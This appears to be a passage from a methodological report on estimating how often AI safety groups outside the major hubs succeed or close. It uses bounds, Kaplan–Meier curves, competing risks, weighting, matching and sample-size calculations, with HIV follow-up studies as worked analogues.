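Sempere skipped the five grants because of a conflict of interest, not because they were hard to evaluate, so someone without that conflict could probably rate several of them. Until someone does, we can only say that the success rate for all 28 grants is between 39 and 79 percent.

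A larger sample would not narrow the bounds. If 26 percent of outcomes were unknown in a review of 2,300 grants, the bounds would still be 26 points apart. The bounds also depend on every known rating being correct. Three of the grants counted as failures were "not as successful as hoped for", and a lenient assessor might count them as successes, which would move the bounds for the 23 grants to 61 and 87 percent.

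Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain that, except in special cases, researchers need untestable assumptions to get a single figure from a survey with missing answers, but can calculate bounds without them. Even wide bounds can be enough for some decisions, despite the common complaint that they aren't useful. A funder who wanted at least half of the 23 grants to meet expectations would need only one success among the six unknowns, which would bring the total to 12, or 52 percent. A funder who wanted 80 percent could stop investigating, because even six successes would not be enough.

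A researcher can also try assumptions between the two extremes. *Adjusting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up* does this for five HIV treatment programmes in sub-Saharan Africa. It assumes that patients who stopped coming to the clinic died more often than the others by a stated factor, then recalculates the death rate. Plausible factors raised the programmes' estimated mortality by 27 to 73 percent. If the Long-Term Future Fund's six unknown grants succeeded half as often as the known ones, the success rate for all 23 grants would be 56 percent.

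### Young groups and survival curves

Survival analysis deals with censoring by using the time that a young group has already lasted, without guessing about the rest.

Suppose a researcher follows ten groups. Two close during the first year. Three of the remaining eight are so new that the study ends when they are one year old. The researcher follows the other five for a second year, and one of them closes.

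| Year | Groups followed through the year | Closures | Share that survived the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 80% |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 80% |

To last two years, a group has to survive the first year and then the second, so the estimated two-year survival rate is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. A survival curve for these groups would start at 100 percent, drop to 80 and then drop to 64. With n groups under observation just before each closure date and d closures on that date, the general formula is:

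survival = (1 − d1/n1) × (1 − d2/n2) × ...

This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) works through with medical data.

The estimate of 64 percent is better than two simpler ones, though with ten groups it is very imprecise, and a simple 95 percent interval runs from about 30 to 98 percent. Seven of the ten groups were open when last seen, but reporting 70 percent assumes that the three youngest will all survive a year that has not happened yet. Dropping those three gives four survivors out of seven, or 57 percent, which is too low because it leaves out three groups that survived their first year.

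The method assumes that the three youngest groups face the same risk in their second year as the five older ones did. That is reasonable if the groups differ only in when they started, but not if a major funder has since closed or if the researcher lost touch with the three because their founders stopped answering email. Silence may mean that a group has stopped, so the researcher should treat the outcomes of such groups as unknown and calculate bounds.

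Some groups enter the records late. If a group opened in January 2019 but first appears in a directory from January 2021, it should join the calculation only from January 2021, at the start of its third year. This avoids counting years in which a closure would have gone unseen, which was a problem with the 2025 headcount. Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018) used the same approach in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients* for Zambian patients who had started treatment before the study period.

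### Separate curves for pivots and relocations

A group that pivots to drones can no longer close as an AI safety group, so it would be a mistake to treat it like a young group whose future is not yet observed. Satagopan and colleagues call this kind of exit a competing risk. One of their examples is a breast cancer patient who has her ovaries removed as a precaution. She is still alive and in the study, but her chance of developing ovarian cancer has fallen sharply.

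Suppose a researcher follows 20 non-hub groups for two full years and records how each one first left the cohort.

| First exit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Actual share after two years | Estimate if other exits count as censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 4 | 3 | 35% | 40% |
| Pivoted | 2 | 2 | 20% | 25% |
| Moved to a hub | 2 | 1 | 15% | 17.5% |
| Any exit | 8 | 6 | 70% | 82.5% (sum of the three) |

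The last column is wrong because it adds up to more exits than there were. To correct the closure figure, the researcher multiplies the share of groups still in place at the start of each year by the share of those groups that closed that year, then adds the results. In year two, 60 percent of the groups were still in place and a quarter of those closed, which is 15 percent of the cohort. Adding the 20 percent that closed in year one gives 35 percent.

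The 40 percent figure would be an estimate of the share of groups that would have closed if none had pivoted or moved. It would be a good estimate only if the groups that left had faced the same risk of closure as the rest. Groups that pivoted may have faced a higher risk because they were running out of money for AI safety, while groups that moved to London may have faced a lower risk because they were doing unusually well.

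Relocations also need their own curve because the work continues. A researcher studying whether AI safety work lasts should keep following a group after it moves and record any later closure in London. If the question is whether groups stay in their home countries, the move itself counts as the exit.

### Weighting for groups that nobody could trace

Researchers can also give more weight to the kinds of groups that are hard to trace. Suppose a cohort has 20 groups that published in English and 20 that did not. Researchers trace 16 of the English-language groups and find that 8 succeeded. They trace 8 of the others and find that 2 succeeded. The success rate among all the traced groups is 10 out of 24, or 42 percent.

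That figure overweights the groups that published in English. Each traced English-language group should count as 1.25 groups (20 ÷ 16), and each of the other traced groups as 2.5 (20 ÷ 8). The weighted number of successes is then 8 × 1.25 + 2 × 2.5 = 15 out of 40, or 37.5 percent.

*Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* points out that weighting requires information about the missing cases, which researchers often lack. For a cohort drawn from old grant lists, they have at least the date and size of each grant. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* identifies very large weights as another danger. If the researcher had traced only one of the 20 groups that did not publish in English, its result would have stood for all 20.

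Weighting overestimates the success rate when groups become untraceable because they failed. In the example, the researcher assumes that the 16 untraced groups did as well as traced groups that published in the same language. If all 16 had failed and vanished for that reason, the true success rate would be 25 percent, but the researcher would have the same data and the weighted estimate would still be 37.5 percent.

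HIV clinics face a severe form of this problem, because patients who die stop coming to appointments. *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up* (Kiragga, Castelnuovo and colleagues, 2013) tested weighting at a clinic in Kampala that had lost touch with 806 of its 5,633 patients. Staff looked for the 406 of them who had left contact details and found out what had happened to 176, of whom 107 had died. The paper then weighted those 176 to represent all 806.

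| Time since starting treatment | Deaths, uncorrected | Deaths, weighted | Deaths in a closely followed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| 2 years | 6.6% | 15.8% | 17.5% |
| 3 years | 7.4% | 18.5% | 19.0% |

The closely followed group was 559 patients at the same clinic, and researchers had lost track of almost none of them. The weighted figure was well below this group's in the first year but very close to it by the third. The close match may be partly luck, because 89 percent of the closely followed patients had advanced disease when they started treatment, compared with 71 percent of the others.

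Weighting worked fairly well in Kampala because the clinic used lost patients it had later traced to stand in for those it never found. Patients who were still attending would have been a poor substitute. The equivalent for AI safety groups is to choose a random sample of those that an ordinary search could not trace and search much harder for them. Holmes and colleagues did this with patients in Zambia, where 28,111 had dropped out of contact. Health workers searched for 2,892 of them by phone, bicycle and motorcycle, and the estimated two-year death rate among all patients rose from 1.9 to 7.0 percent.

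They still could not find out whether a quarter of the patients they looked for were alive. About 17 percent of those they traced had died. The death rate for the whole sample would be roughly 13 percent if every untraced patient had survived and 38 percent if all of them had died. Coppock et al. (2017) recommend combining a second, more intensive search like this one with worst-case bounds for the cases that remain missing.

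In the cohort of 40, the bounds before any follow-up are 25 and 65 percent. Suppose the researcher picks 8 of the 16 untraced groups at random, spends several days on each, and finds that one succeeded and five failed, while two remain unknown. Each of the eight represents two untraced groups, so the lowest possible estimate is now 12 successes out of 40 (30 percent) and the highest is 16 (40 percent). A different random eight could have given a different range. With only 16 groups missing, the researcher might as well look for all of them, but sampling would save a lot of work if there were hundreds.

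### A matched comparison with hub groups

Hubs contain many large research organizations, and a student course in Zagreb would look weak beside them wherever it was based. For each non-hub group, the researcher should look for a hub group that started at about the same time, with a similar staff size and first grant and the same type of work. A two-person training programme that began in Warsaw in 2021 with $80,000 could be paired with a London programme of similar size and age, but not with a 30-person research lab.

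The researcher should match hub and non-hub groups on facts from their first few months. Matching on current staff or budget would leave out every group that no longer has any, which would bring back survivorship bias. Some non-hub groups will have no good match, and the researcher should report their results separately so readers can see which kinds of group the comparison leaves out.

Even well-matched groups can differ in ways that affect their success. If funders ask a stranger in Jakarta for more evidence than someone they know in Berkeley, the Jakarta groups that get a first grant may be stronger from the start. Ambitious founders may also move to London before starting their groups, which then count as hub groups. So although the comparison can show how similar groups fared in different places, we can't use it to determine how the Warsaw programme would have done if it had started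 in London.

Even if the researcher searches equally hard for both sets of groups, more outcomes may remain unknown in one set than in the other. Suppose the cohort of 40 non-hub groups is matched with 40 hub groups, and the researcher has not yet done the intensive follow-up.

| Groups | Successes | Failures | Unknown | Known outcomes only | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hub | 10 | 14 | 16 | 42% | 25–65% |
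| Hub | 14 | 20 | 6 | 41% | 35–50% |

On the known outcomes, the two sets seem to perform equally well. But given the bounds, the hub groups could be up to 25 points ahead or up to 30 points behind. Narrowing the non-hub bounds to 30 and 40 percent would reduce those maximum gaps to 20 and 5 points. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher would also have to follow up the six hub groups with unknown outcomes just as thoroughly.

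### Why survival is a poor measure of quality

Groups in different places may do equally good work and still have different chances of getting a second grant. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders and estimates what each will give in 2026. The estimates total about $1.85 billion, with some double counting. The six funders that take general applications account for roughly $140 million of this, or 8 percent.

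Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder, also has open calls for particular kinds of work, including training programmes and events, so the 8 percent understates the options open to founders whom no grantmaker knows. But Coefficient Giving usually finds grantees through its own research, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that expects to give up to $100 million, does not respond to most proposals. This probably favours founders who already know grantmakers, many of whom live in the hubs.

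Some funders favour places outside the main hubs. The Astralis Foundation, which pools donations from several countries, concentrates on AI safety in Asia and Europe and has funded the Singapore AI Safety Hub. In August 2026 it planned to reach about $100 million for the year. It does not take unsolicited requests, so a group in Singapore that Astralis knows may now raise money more easily than an unknown group in Oxford.

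Unequal access to money can mislead an assessor. Suppose 40 hub groups and 40 non-hub groups each have a two-year grant, and 10 of each succeed in that time. Funders then renew grants more readily in the hubs, and every group without a renewal closes.

| | Hub | Non-hub |
|---|---|---|
| Successful groups renewed | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Unsuccessful groups renewed | 15 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Share of all groups that survive | 58% | 38% |
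| Success rate among survivors | 35% | 40% |

The hub and non-hub groups performed equally well, but comparing survival would make the hub groups look better, and comparing only the survivors' achievements would make the non-hub groups look better. To see that they were equal, a researcher has to assess what every group achieved in its first two years, when all of them had money, including the groups that later closed.

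Researchers may disagree about whether to adjust for later funding as well. Easier fundraising is one of the advantages of being in London, so it should matter to a founder deciding where to start a group. It matters much less to a foundation that can promise a group in Warsaw five years of support. Researchers could report results with and without the adjustment, but a group's later funding depends partly on how well it did, so adjusting for it could hide real differences in performance.

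### How many groups a comparison needs

Small differences in success rates are hard to detect. The usual design accepts a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and aims for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. If the two true success rates are p1 and p2, the number of groups needed on each side is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

| Non-hub success rate | Hub success rate | Groups needed on each side |
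|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 1,250 |
| 25% | 35% | 330 |
| 25% | 40% | 150 |
| 25% | 50% | 55 |

A difference of 15 percentage points between hub and non-hub groups would matter to most funders, but a study with 40 groups of each kind would detect it only about 30 percent of the time. The two tables behind the 2025 headcount list fewer than 120 AI safety organizations worldwide, including those in the hubs. A study of 150 non-hub groups would therefore need much fuller lists and would probably have to combine several regions and many founding years.

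Comparing closure rates takes just as many groups. A study needs about 65 closures in total to detect a twofold difference in closure rates between hub and non-hub groups. If 11 percent of non-hub groups and 5.5 percent of hub groups closed each year, the researcher would have to follow roughly 145 groups of each kind for three years to see that many closures.

These figures assume that the groups succeed or fail independently, but many depend on the same few funders. One funder's collapse can close several groups in the same month. Forty groups with one funder may provide little more evidence about closure than a handful with separate funders. A larger sample also reduces only chance variation and does not narrow the worst-case bounds that come from unknown outcomes.

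A funder who uses past success rates to judge the next group has to allow for chance, even if the data include every group in both regions, because the same founders with the same plans could easily have had better or worse luck. A researcher with complete data can ignore chance when making a purely historical claim, such as "25 percent of the groups founded in these years succeeded", because there is no larger population to sample from.

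A small study is still worth doing if the researcher reports the range of differences that fit the data. If 10 of 40 non-hub groups and 16 of 40 hub groups succeeded, and every outcome was known, the 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates would run from non-hub groups being 5 percentage points ahead to hub groups being 35 points ahead. Reporting only that the study "found no significant difference" would encourage readers to think the two kinds of group had performed equally well.
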